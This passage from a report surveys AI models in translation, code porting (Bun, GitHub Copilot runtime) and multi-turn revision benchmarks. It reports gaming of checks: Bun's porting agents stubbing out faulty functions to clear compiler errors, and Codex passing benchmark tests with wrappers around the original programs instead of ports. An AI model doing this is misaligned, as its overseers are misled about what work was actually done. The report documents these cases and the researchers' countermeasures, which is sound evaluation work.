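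| English to Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 87.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 78.5 |

Different annotators scored each row, so only scores within a row are comparable. Human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that included them. In the other nine, at least one system beat them by more than chance would explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system or tied for best in 14 of the 16 pairs.

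The human translators were professionals, but their work may not have had the revision that a publisher or court would require. The annotators also disagreed considerably, with a correlation of only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese on passages they all scored. For Serbian, a researcher who re-examined the annotations found correct passages marked as errors and nonexistent words left unmarked. After the researcher re-annotated 40 documents, Gemini still beat the human translation.

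Automatic scores would have given a different winner. The entry Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the evaluated language pairs, yet human annotators placed it between eighth and twelfth for English to Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers used similar automatic scores in training. A company that picks a translation model by its published automatic score could likewise end up with one that people rate lower.

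The 2026 contest came closer to software work. WMT (2026) attached instructions to the texts on matters such as glossaries, formality, and valid JSON or HTML output. Developers also use these two formats for catalogs and web pages. WMT counted failure to follow an instruction as an error. Annotators compared several translations of the same text at once, as described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), and the organizers gradually showed them fewer translations from the weaker systems.

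*In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators in the evaluation marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and rated about half of them major. The published data doesn't record the type of error, so it can't show how often a system broke the required format.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the entries with an LLM judge instead of the human annotators. GPT-5.5 was consistently near the top. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, and ranged from 8th to 20th in the seven language pairs that included them. LLM judges tend to rank systems much as people do. *Hy-MT3* reports that the best one in WMT26 scored 0.924 for agreement with human rankings, where 1 is full agreement. But LLM judges may be biased against one kind of translation, and the human translations differ enough from the other entries that such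 a bias could affect their rank.

### Languages with less training text

In the 2025 table, the models did worst relative to human translators in Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic. In Icelandic, Gemini trailed the human translator by 10 points and Claude trailed by 40. Systems tended to write the standard Arabic of formal texts instead of Egyptian Arabic, and they often produced Swahili instead of Maasai, another East African language. Gemini scored highest in Maasai with 9.8 out of 100, and the human translator got 9.6. Such low scores, even for a human, suggest a problem with the evaluation as well as with the translations.

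Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap. *Hy-MT3* reports results on a standard set of general sentences, scored by two LLM judges. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 95.2 between English and 31 other major languages, and 93.8 between English and 64 languages with less training text. The small Gemma4-E4B averaged 89.1 and 69.8 on the same two groups. A developer who runs a small model to save money or keep the text private should therefore test it on each language separately.

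Automatic judges may also be less reliable in these languages. For translations between Mandarin and five languages and varieties spoken in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 by Tencent's method and 71.8 by an older one. For translations between English and the major languages, the two methods' scores differed by only about three points.

Polish wasn't among the WMT25 languages. Czech is a close relative with similar grammar and a comparable amount of text online, so a current model's Polish is probably good. This guess applies more to running text than to isolated button labels.

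### Mistranslations in ordinary text

Tencent also analyzed errors in 5,000 samples of everyday text from ten fields, including technology, medicine and law. Here the two LLM judges marked the errors, with no human raters. The table shows the share of samples with at least one error of each type for Tencent's previous model and its new one:

| Error | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
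| Wrong or inconsistent term | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Ignored instruction | 16.5% | 9.8% |
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |

Despite the large improvement, nearly a third of the new model's translations contained a mistranslation, about 400 times the rate of placeholder errors in its game translations. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, and people rated one set while models rated the other. Many of the mistranslations were probably slight, since 70.9% of the samples scored at least 90 out of 100. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the checking should focus on meaning.

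In one example, the older model translated a personal name, Xia Yuyu, literally as "summer rains". The English sentence was fluent, so only a comparison with the Chinese would reveal the error. A translated manual can hide errors in the same way. If the English says that the program moves photos to the "Removed" folder and the Polish says that it deletes them, the Polish sentence is wrong but still fluent and plausible.

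The same report includes a test of instructions that resemble software work, such as preserving tags, inline code and layout or using a glossary. Models did worse when they had to follow several at once:

| Model | One instruction | Several instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.4 | 83.7 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 91.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.7 | 84.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.4 | 75.5 |

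This is also Tencent's own test, and an LLM judge helped score it. The drop matters for interface text because a button label may have to use the approved term, keep a tag intact and stay within twelve characters.

Models can help find translation errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on some tasks, models agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The models had trouble with minor errors, with marking the exact words at fault and with noticing text in the wrong language or variant. The choice of judge also affects scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of Tencent's two judges and also got the highest score on the everyday texts. On the general translation tests, it ranked first under Tencent's method, but Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first under an older method with a different judge.

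Human judgments of translation quality also vary. When ten annotators trained in English scored the same translations, their scores for a single translation typically differed from its average by about 16 points out of 100. One reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a translation is good, but if a reviewer points to a specific wrong word, the developer can check it.

### Fitting the text on the screen

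Translated text often takes up more space than the original. "Select all" has 10 characters and its Polish translation, *Zaznacz wszystko*, has 16, so a button with a fixed width may cut off the end. Letting the button grow with its text is usually better than asking the model for a shorter label, because abbreviations can be hard to understand. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so most of the layout has to be mirrored.

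A model given only the catalog can't detect any of these problems. Finding them requires opening the Polish version and checking every window and error message. A coding agent can do much of this by changing the language, clicking through the program and taking screenshots, where cut-off words and leftover English are fairly easy to spot.

The check should also cover the writing system. In WMT25, some systems meant to write Serbian in Cyrillic used the Latin alphabet, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 99.7% of its words. A program can detect this by counting the letters from each alphabet. Telling Maasai from Swahili is harder because both use the Latin alphabet.

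The manual should be translated last because it has to quote the final labels. If an agent translates it earlier and someone then shortens a button's label, the manual will quote the old label, and comparing it with the English manual won't reveal the error. Commands, file names and links should stay as they are unless the program itself has changed them. Screenshots have to come from the Polish version. An agent that writes tutorials by operating the program, like the one Microsoft used for Excel, could in principle repeat each task in Polish and take new screenshots.

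### Correcting a machine translation

Translators call the correction of a machine's draft post-editing. The FACET ranking of WMT26 includes a human entry made this way, and it did far better than the translations written from scratch:

| Human entry | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Corrected machine translation | 1.3 |
| Translation from scratch | 13.3 |

The corrected machine translations ranked first or second in every language pair that included them. A person correcting a good draft may simply produce a better text than a person translating from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* suggests another explanation. Machine translations tend to follow the structure of the original, and much of that structure remains after correction. An LLM judge may tolerate this and penalize the freer choices of people who translate from scratch. The paper leaves the question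 to the human evaluation.

The WMT25 re-examination of Serbian gives some support to the second explanation. The researcher also marked passages that departed from the original but sounded completely natural. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's, but around 1% or less in GPT-4.1's and Claude 4's. Translations get no credit for such passages when evaluators mark only errors.

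Accuracy usually matters more than naturalness in interface text, so correcting a draft makes sense. The corrector needs more than the two catalogs, though. Even an excellent Polish translator who sees only "Open" beside *Otwórz* can't tell that the label is a status and should be *Otwarty*, but would notice at once in the running program.

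## Porting code from one programming language to another

Coding agents have ported programs of several hundred thousand lines that people now use every day. When agents work alone in benchmarks, though, they rarely produce an exact replacement for a whole program. A developer can check a port against the old program, but only on the inputs that someone tries.

### Translate a part, then compare

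Teams port programs for practical reasons. Danjou's *i shipped rust i cant write rust* describes a Python command-line tool that was slow to start and awkward to install on Windows. A Rust program is a single file that starts at once and runs without Python installed. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft moved the software behind its Copilot Cowork assistant from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

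To port the photo program, an agent first splits it into parts and works out which parts depend on which. The fingerprint function depends on none of the others, so the agent can translate it first, then grouping, then deletion. After translating each part, the agent runs the Rust compiler, which rejects code with mismatched types and many kinds of memory error. The agent uses the compiler's error messages to fix the code.

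Once the fingerprint function compiles, the agent runs the Python and Rust versions on the same thousand photos and compares the fingerprints. If the two fingerprints for photo 613 differ, the agent looks for what is unusual about that photo, repairs the Rust code and runs the comparison again. When all the parts match, it runs both complete programs on copies of the same folder and compares the files that remain.

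Research systems organize code translation in different ways. AlphaTrans, as described in *ParEval-Repo* (2025), breaks a Java repository into fragments, translates them into Python and repeatedly checks that the translations behave like the originals. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) divides the work among four agents, including an analyzer, a planner and a validator.

### The old program as an oracle

The old program supplies the correct answers for this comparison, so nobody has to write them down. *T2J-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for moving machine learning code from one Python library to another, instructs its agent to run the original whenever the code's intended behavior is unclear. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild programs from scratch and lets them run the originals. A model can therefore discover any behavior covered by the hidden tests by running the same command on the original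 program.

A new interface has no such reference. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) makes the same contrast and calls the existing application a specification for the agent. It also warns that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behavior.

The oracle shows only whether the two programs agree. If the Python version deletes a photo it should keep, a faithful port will delete it too. The old program's results can also change with the machine it runs on. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that 40 original programs from ProgramBench passed only 18,642 of their 39,857 tests in the new environment. The researchers judged the ports only on the tests the originals passed, since a test that the original fails can't show whether a port preserves its behavior.

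### A division that compiles and gives the wrong answer

Integer division rounds down in Python and toward zero in Rust. `7 // 2` in Python and `7 / 2` in Rust both give 3, but `-7 // 2` in Python gives -4 and `-7 / 2` in Rust gives -3. A model that replaces every `//` with `/` produces code that compiles but can give wrong results when one of the numbers is negative.

This could make the photo program delete the wrong file. Computers commonly store a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so earlier dates are negative. Someone who has scanned old family photos may have given the files their original dates. Suppose the program finds the oldest copy by converting seconds to whole days with `seconds // 86400`, and two copies of a picture have dates on either side of New Year 1970:

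| Date of the copy | Seconds | Day in Python | Day in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 1969, 11 p.m. | -3,600 | -1 | 0 |
| January 1, 1970, 1 a.m. | 3,600 | 0 | 0 |

The Python program keeps the first copy because it is a day older. The Rust program assigns both copies to the same day and may delete the first. A test with these two files would reveal the fault, but a comparison on 40,000 recent photos would not. Using `seconds.div_euclid(86400)` in the Rust program gives the same days as the Python code.

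### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because some of its code used memory after freeing it and some never freed it. Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes.

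*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust in May. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, used a prerelease version of the company's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours discussing how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents also worked out how long the memory for each data field had to last. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each Rust file, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.

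None of this code worked at first. Dividing it into packages exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which agents repaired one package at a time. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to have them reject such workarounds.

Bun's tests made the port possible because they are written in TypeScript, so the same files could test both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. The port passed the suite on all six supported platforms, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were running. The agents did not skip or delete any tests.

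The port took 11 days and used about $165,000 worth of tokens. Sumner spent most of those days watching the agents, correcting their instructions and reading parts of the old and new code side by side. He estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year.

By July 8, the team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked before the port but not after) and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things, like the division in the photo program. In one case, the Zig code performed an action inside an `assert`, a check that a condition holds. The agents translated this as `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of the version that users receive, along with any action inside it. The developers' version worked, but some users' pages stopped updating correctly when they edited a file.

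Another regression, which more than a million checks failed to catch, came from an unfinished translation. An agent had put in 64 as a placeholder where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. It was still a test release in July, but Anthropic had been shipping it inside Claude Code since June 17. The blogger Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code.

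### GitHub: one component at a time

GitHub ported its Copilot runtime, which runs Copilot's sessions, tools and model calls, from TypeScript to Rust. The port produced 800,000 lines of production code, according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, drove most of the work.

Sumner had replaced everything at once, but GitHub replaced one component per pull request and kept releasing the product while its code was split between the two languages. This requires a bridge that lets code in each language call the other, and GitHub used N-API, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing end-to-end tests, which operate the whole product, ran against the replacement code throughout. For one large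 component, Toub split the work among 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the repository.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Rust code | About 780,000 lines by July | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human work | One engineer for most of the 11 days | About three weeks of Toub's time, plus colleagues' work |
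| Switch to Rust | All at once | One component at a time, over 135 releases |

GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the changes. No person read all 800,000 lines. Downie's summary doesn't include a count of the defects that appeared afterward, so this port's reliability is harder to judge than that of Bun's port.

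Both accounts come from companies that sell the tools they used, and a company is less likely to publish an article about a port it abandoned. The engineers' estimates of how long people would have taken are guesses. The stronger evidence is that both programs are in use.

A smaller port shows how strictly old and new code can be compared. Willison (2026) quotes the developer who ported part of the Ladybird browser from C++ to Rust. This part reads JavaScript and converts it into simpler instructions. The two versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output for both the structure of the JavaScript and the final instructions. Few programs have intermediate results that are so easy to compare. The port took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts, and produced 25,000 lines of Rust with no known regressions.

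### Agents working alone

Benchmarks test agents without an engineer to watch and correct them. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 21 real projects to translate into another language. The agents had up to four hours for each project and couldn't see the 11,616 tests. These tests operate a program from outside, through its commands or web requests, so the same tests can check both the original and the port.

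Across four combinations of agent and model, with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, the results depended heavily on size:

| Size of the original | Projects | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 6 | 66.9% |
| 50,000 lines or more | 12 | 15.3% |

The first figure is based on three projects, one of them only 14 lines long, and a single failed run accounts for nearly all the lost points. The photo program would belong in this group.

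On large projects, the agents often stopped far too early. Codex wrote 1,059 lines of code to replace Hugo, a website generator with 122,000. Ports of Taskwarrior, a to-do list manager with more than 52 commands, typically included only 10 to 12 of them. Claude Code averaged 38.5 minutes of work per project, so the time limit probably wasn't the main problem.

Other low scores each came from a single mistake. In one translation of tokei, a program that counts lines of code, an off-by-one error in the count caused 96% of the tests to fail. The error might have taken minutes to fix, but the agent had no access to the tests that would have revealed it. Some difficulties came from differences between the languages. Gitleaks, which searches code for passwords, depends on text patterns written for Go, and Rust's standard pattern library interprets some of them differently.

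An agent can also pass the tests without porting the code. In an early trial with ten projects, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but for five of the projects it had written a wrapper, a small program that runs the original and passes on its output. For two others, it had used existing libraries or projects. Li and colleagues then banned these shortcuts in the instructions.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) checks for such shortcuts in its scoring. Seven of its 20 tasks are translations between languages, such as from C to Rust. An LLM judge first reads the code to decide whether the new language has really replaced the old one. The port must then pass all of the task's fixed tests, about 6,500 on average. Finally, six other agents get both versions and an hour each to find an input on which the two behave differently. A difference counts only if the agent supplies a test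 that the original passes and the port fails.

Eight models made 182 attempts at the language translations, using various settings:

| Requirement | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|
| Started | 182 |
| Replaced the old code | 100 |
| Also passed every fixed test | 12 |
| Also survived all six agents | 4 |

This is partly because the rule is strict. Across all 20 tasks, which also include changes of framework and build tools, 340 attempts replaced the old code. Of those, 58% passed at least 99% of the tests, but only 26% passed them all. Eighteen attempts failed exactly one test, but even one failure can matter to users. Four models rebuilt a web application with new page addresses, which would have broken every saved bookmark, and each failed only one of 21,769 tests.

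### Why the large ports went better

The Bun port succeeded even though Bun had more than ten times as much code as the largest language task in SWE Refactor Bench. Sumner's agents could see the tests while they worked, but the models in both benchmarks could not. The Bun agents also used far more computing power. Claude Opus 5, the best model in SWE Refactor Bench, cost about $75 per task at its best setting, and nobody intervened when it made mistakes.

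The standard was also different. A port with 19 regressions would probably have failed Hong and colleagues' checks, but it was good enough for Bun's developers, who could fix each fault as it came up. Neither benchmark varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The benchmarks also didn't test Claude Fable 5 or the models released in November.

The test suite is the easiest of these advantages to copy for the photo program. Before the port begins, the program's owner can collect difficult folders, then have the agent run both the original and the port on them after every change.

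### Differences that the tests miss

In SWE Refactor Bench, 88 ports across all the tasks replaced the old code and passed every fixed test. The six agents then found that 60 of these ports behaved differently from the original program. An agent that found a difference typically took 17 minutes. A Go program for reading data files, for example, accepted a comma in the seconds of a time, as in `21:59:43,10`, but the Zig port treated the same value as ordinary text. The benchmark's designers are unlikely to have thought of that test, because the comma rule is in Go's library and not in the program itself.

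The same method would work on the photo program. The owner could give a second agent both versions and an hour to find a folder that they handle differently. If it finds one, the owner can run both versions on a copy of the folder and see the difference without knowing any Rust. If it finds none, that is some evidence that the versions behave the same, but not proof.

### Speed and security

A port can pass every test and still be slow. The speed gains in the two large ports were very different. Jovanović reports that in GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as before when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another one. Bun became only 2% to 5% faster, but Zig was already a fast language. The photo program probably spends much of its time reading files from the disk, which Rust can't speed up.

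Agents can also optimize code after it has been ported. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, agents rewrote 92 functions in ported programs and proved that each new version was equivalent to the one it replaced. The rewritten functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the complete programs ran only 1.12 times as fast because most of a program's running time goes to other code.

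Ordinary tests check that a program handles expected inputs, but attackers look for inputs nobody expected. After merging the port, Bun's team put it through 11 rounds of automated security review. They also set up fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. After 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, the code that reads files in various formats, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests to fix faults. Sumner doesn't say how many of these faults were already in the Zig version.

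Rust's protection also has limits, because programmers can mark blocks of code as `unsafe`, which lets them do things with memory that the compiler can't check. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside such blocks. Most of the blocks were a single line that dealt with C or C++ code, which Bun still uses heavily.

### Code that keeps the old language's habits

A port can be written in Rust and still be organized like the original. One task in SWE Refactor Bench is to port cmark, a C program that converts formatted text, to Rust. Five of 26 attempts passed every fixed test, but the LLM judge rejected all five. They followed the C code statement by statement and managed memory by hand, so they lost the safety that was the reason for moving to Rust. On a sample of 156 attempts from six tasks, including cmark, the judge agreed with human reviewers 89.7% of the time. When it was wrong, it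 was usually too strict.

Sumner chose a close translation because Bun's developers knew the Zig code and could find their way around a Rust version that looked like it, and reviewers could compare the two files side by side. The plan was to rewrite the code gradually in a more natural Rust style after the release, which is a sensible order if the team does the later rewrite.

For the photo program, the second step may never happen. Its owner knows Python, so a literal port would be the easiest version for them to read and compare with the original, but a Rust programmer who takes over later may find it strange and hard to change. Comparing outputs cannot show which version is better, so someone who knows Rust has to read the code.

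## Improving a result over several rounds of prompting

Most people don't accept an assistant's first draft, but report what is wrong and check the revision. A few rounds of this can improve a draft a great deal, but any revision can also break something that worked, and this happened often in tests of interfaces. The best-supported remedy is to check the old features as well as the new one after every round.

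### What happens in a round

Suppose the button in the photo window still reads "Delete 12 photos" after the owner has unticked three. The owner types, "The number on the button doesn't change." The model's context now contains this message along with the original request, the code and the earlier messages. The model writes a revised version, and the owner tries the button again. If it now shows 9, the round has worked, unless the revision broke something the owner didn't try.

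A tool can also report the fault. A coding agent gets compiler errors and test results without the owner's help, so it may go through dozens of rounds before the owner sees anything. Each kind of feedback reveals some faults and misses others:

| Feedback | What the model learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or build error | Where the code is invalid, often down to the line | A button with no handler |
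| Failed test | What the program should have done and what it did | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Screenshot | Which elements overlap, get cut off or are absent | A Delete button that leaves the files on the disk |
| Another model's criticism | Possible faults in the code or the running program | Faults it misjudges, and it may report some that don't exist |
| A person's comment | What the user actually wanted | Faults in parts the person didn't open again |

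In UI2App, for example, build errors helped models repair many of the applications but couldn't reveal dead buttons. In *EVOGENUI-BENCH*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of evidence helps an LLM judge decide whether a revised interface works. People had passed half of the 240 test cases and failed the other half. With all the evidence, the judge was right 87.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 78.3% without the screenshot, 67.5% without the source code, and 55.0% without the record of an agent clicking through the interface, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

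One of their examples is a drone simulator by Claude Opus 4.7. It had a control for the strength of the drone's steering corrections and a button to run a test. The agent tried three new settings and got exactly the same results each time. A screenshot would still show a convincing page of measurements. In another interface, for scheduling a film festival, every attempt to reserve a slot failed because the page sent outdated codes to the server. The cause could be found in the server's log.

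Each round consists of finding faults and repairing them, and this experiment measured only how well a judge finds them. Finding them still matters, because the model is unlikely to repair a fault that nobody has reported.

### A simple model of repeated repair

Suppose a program has D faults, and each round removes a share f of them and adds b new ones:

`D(next) = (1 − f) × D + b`

With 20 faults, f = 0.5 and b = 1, the first round removes 10 faults and adds 1 on average, which leaves 11. The next two rounds leave averages of 6.5 and 4.25. The count settles when each round adds as many faults as it removes, so that f × D = b. Here, D = b / f = 2.

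The first three rounds reduce the number of faults by almost 16, and all later rounds together by about two more. A program that starts with one fault gets worse, averaging 1.5 faults after one round. Even if every round repaired all the existing faults (f = 1), the one it added would remain, so the number can get close to zero only if the rounds stop adding faults.

The numbers are invented, and the formula is simplified. It assumes that f and b stay the same, but the easy faults usually get fixed first, and a request for a large new feature probably adds more faults than a request to correct a label. It counts a misaligned button and a lost photo as equally bad. It also assumes that the user always keeps the latest version, but someone who saves every version can discard a round that made things worse.

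### Ten rounds on one website

*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, January 2026) measures how much working behavior later rounds of prompting break. The benchmark contains 100 conversations about websites such as shops and art portfolios. Each conversation has ten requests, which average 94 words each. An LLM plays the user and adapts each request to the current state of the site. An agent then operates the site to check it against 3,676 tests, most of which the researchers had corrected by hand. The agent's verdicts matched those of people 80.2% of the time.

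The forgetting rate compares how many tests the finished site passes with how many it passed when each feature was added. If the photo window passed 30 tests as its first nine requests were carried out, but the final version passes only 24 of the tests for those requests, the rate is 1 − 24/30, or 20%.

These are the results for six of the 20 models. All columns except the forgetting rate show the percentage of tests passed:

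| Model | All requests at once | Ten rounds of text | Forgetting rate with text | Ten rounds of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2 | 75.0 | 4.5% | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 67.0 | 62.5 | 15.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 68.0 | 57.9 | 9.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 56.0 | 21.4% | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 22.8% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.5 | 33.2 | 46.9% | 36.9 |

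Every model lost some of its earlier work, typically when two requests concerned the same part of a page. For example, a model asked to add a second button to a section might replace the first one, although there was room for both.

Working in rounds was still better for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's test pass rate was 17.8 percentage points higher in rounds than when it got all ten requests in one message, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 32 points lower. A model working in rounds has less to do at once but more chances to damage what it has already built. Part of Claude's drop came from generally performing worse in long conversations, a problem Gemini and GPT-4o largely avoided.

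In the last column, the simulated user drew a sketch or marked up a screenshot instead of writing. Most models did worse with pictures. Wu and colleagues examined 608 tests that GPT-4o or another model passed with text but failed with a picture. Most often, the model had copied the drawing without making it work. For example, it added arrows that didn't turn the page. The quality of the drawings partly explains the lower scores, since only 76% conveyed the intended request faithfully, compared with 98% of the written messages.

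The researchers also built a system called AceCoder to reduce forgetting. After each request, an agent tries the new site and checks it against every request so far. The model then generates the site again with the agent's criticism in its context. They compared this with simpler methods, using GPT-4o and text requests:

| Method | Tests passed | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds | 56.0% | 21.4% |
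| Repeat all earlier requests each time | 62.3% | 6.3% |
| Agent checks only the newest request | 61.2% | 16.1% |
| Model criticizes without using the site | 58.8% | −0.8% |
| Agent checks all requests so far | 65.3% | 0.4% |

A negative rate means that the final site passed slightly more of the earlier tests than it had in the earlier rounds. Reminding the model of old requests prevented most of the forgetting, but using the site also exposed faults that a reminder couldn't. AceCoder helped much less with pictures, where GPT-4o's forgetting rate fell only from 8.0% to 7.2%, perhaps because the critic also had to interpret the drawings.

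### Five requests that must all keep working

EvoGenUI-Bench, the August 2026 benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has a stricter standard. It contains 150 tasks, each with five requests for changes to the same interface. A third of the interfaces mainly present information, a third are small interactive applications, and a third also read and change data on a simulated server. A turn passes only if the interface builds and scores at least 4 out of 5 on each of three criteria: appearance, working as requested, and matching the model's description of it. Features from earlier turns must keep working.

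| Model | Turns passed | Tasks with all five turns passed | Passes followed by another pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 37.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.1% | 13.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.0% | 7.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6% | 6.7% | 68.6% |
| Average or total for all eight models | 42.7% | 11.8% | 66.5% |

The pass rate fell from turn to turn, most sharply in tasks with a server, where it dropped from 39.5% at the second turn to 14.0% at the fourth. Those tasks also had about 12 requirements per turn, four times as many as tasks that presented information, so the server was not the only difficulty.

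A turn can fail because the model broke an old feature or because it didn't add the new one correctly. The researchers examined 110 cases in which a failed turn followed a passing one. In 58 of them (52.7%), the model had broken earlier work, sometimes while also failing the new request. In the other 52, the old features still worked and only the new request failed. Overall, 33.5% of revisions to a passing interface failed, so if these cases are typical, about 18% of all such revisions broke something that had worked.

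The success rates for complete tasks are probably too low. On the balanced set of 240 cases, the automatic judge rejected about 12% of the turns that people had approved. If such mistakes were independent, even a perfect model would get credit for all five turns only 54% of the time. Peng and colleagues also wrote the requests in advance, so the simulated user never reported a fault. A real user who noticed that a button didn't work could ask for a repair before moving on. The results show how easily new requests break an interface, but they don't measure how well a person and a model could repair it together.

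### New code that conflicts with old code

"Forgetting" is often the wrong word for this problem, because the model has not lost track of earlier requests. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models write 542 short Python functions and then make seven changes to each, such as adding input checks, a cache or a log. They ran the original tests after every change.

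Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the functions passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%. Almost half of the functions that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 initially wrote perfectly later lost some working behavior.

Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand. New code conflicted with earlier requirements in 55.7% of them, while the model had lost track of something in only 21.1%. The most common conflict was an overly strict input check. In the photo program, for instance, a request to reject invalid folder names could produce a check that also rejects *Zdjęcia* because of the letter ę. The model may write this check even with the earlier requirements in its context.

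Running the old tests after every change was the only remedy that helped all six models. If fewer tests passed than before, the model was given its last correct version and one more try. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 31.6% to 47.3%. The method had an advantage because it used the same tests that produced the final score, and a real project's tests would miss more. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, but the method doesn't depend on the model. It limits the damage from a bad round by lowering b, as the simple formula suggests.

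### When one request arrives in pieces

In the tests so far, each message was a request for a further change. Users also split a single request over several messages because they remember details one at a time. The owner of the photo program might ask for a function that finds duplicates, then add that it should compare the files' contents, not their names, and then that it should keep the oldest copy.

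In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 600 requests for work such as Python functions, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. They divided each request into pieces, and an LLM playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. Average scores were 39% lower than when the models got the whole request at once. GPT-4.1's success rate on Python functions, for example, fell from 96.6% to 72.6%.

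The new wording explains little of this drop, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message. The drop came mainly from lower consistency. A model's better attempts, measured at the 90th percentile, scored only 16% lower, but the gap between its better and worse attempts at the same request more than doubled.

The models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with guesses and then built on those guesses. With the photo program, a model might first write a function that compares file names. When the owner mentions the contents, it adds a second comparison but leaves the first in place, so the program still misses copies with different names. Even dividing a request into two pieces caused the problem in the two models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

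Translation was an exception. The same two models translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones. Several rounds may have helped some models in FronTalk for a similar reason, since many requests there add a separate feature.

The simulated conversations were simpler than real ones because the user always supplied every detail by the end. The scoring was also generous, since each conversation got the score of its best answer, while a model given the full request had only one try (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, the conference version of the paper).

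The effect is smaller in newer models but persists. When Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

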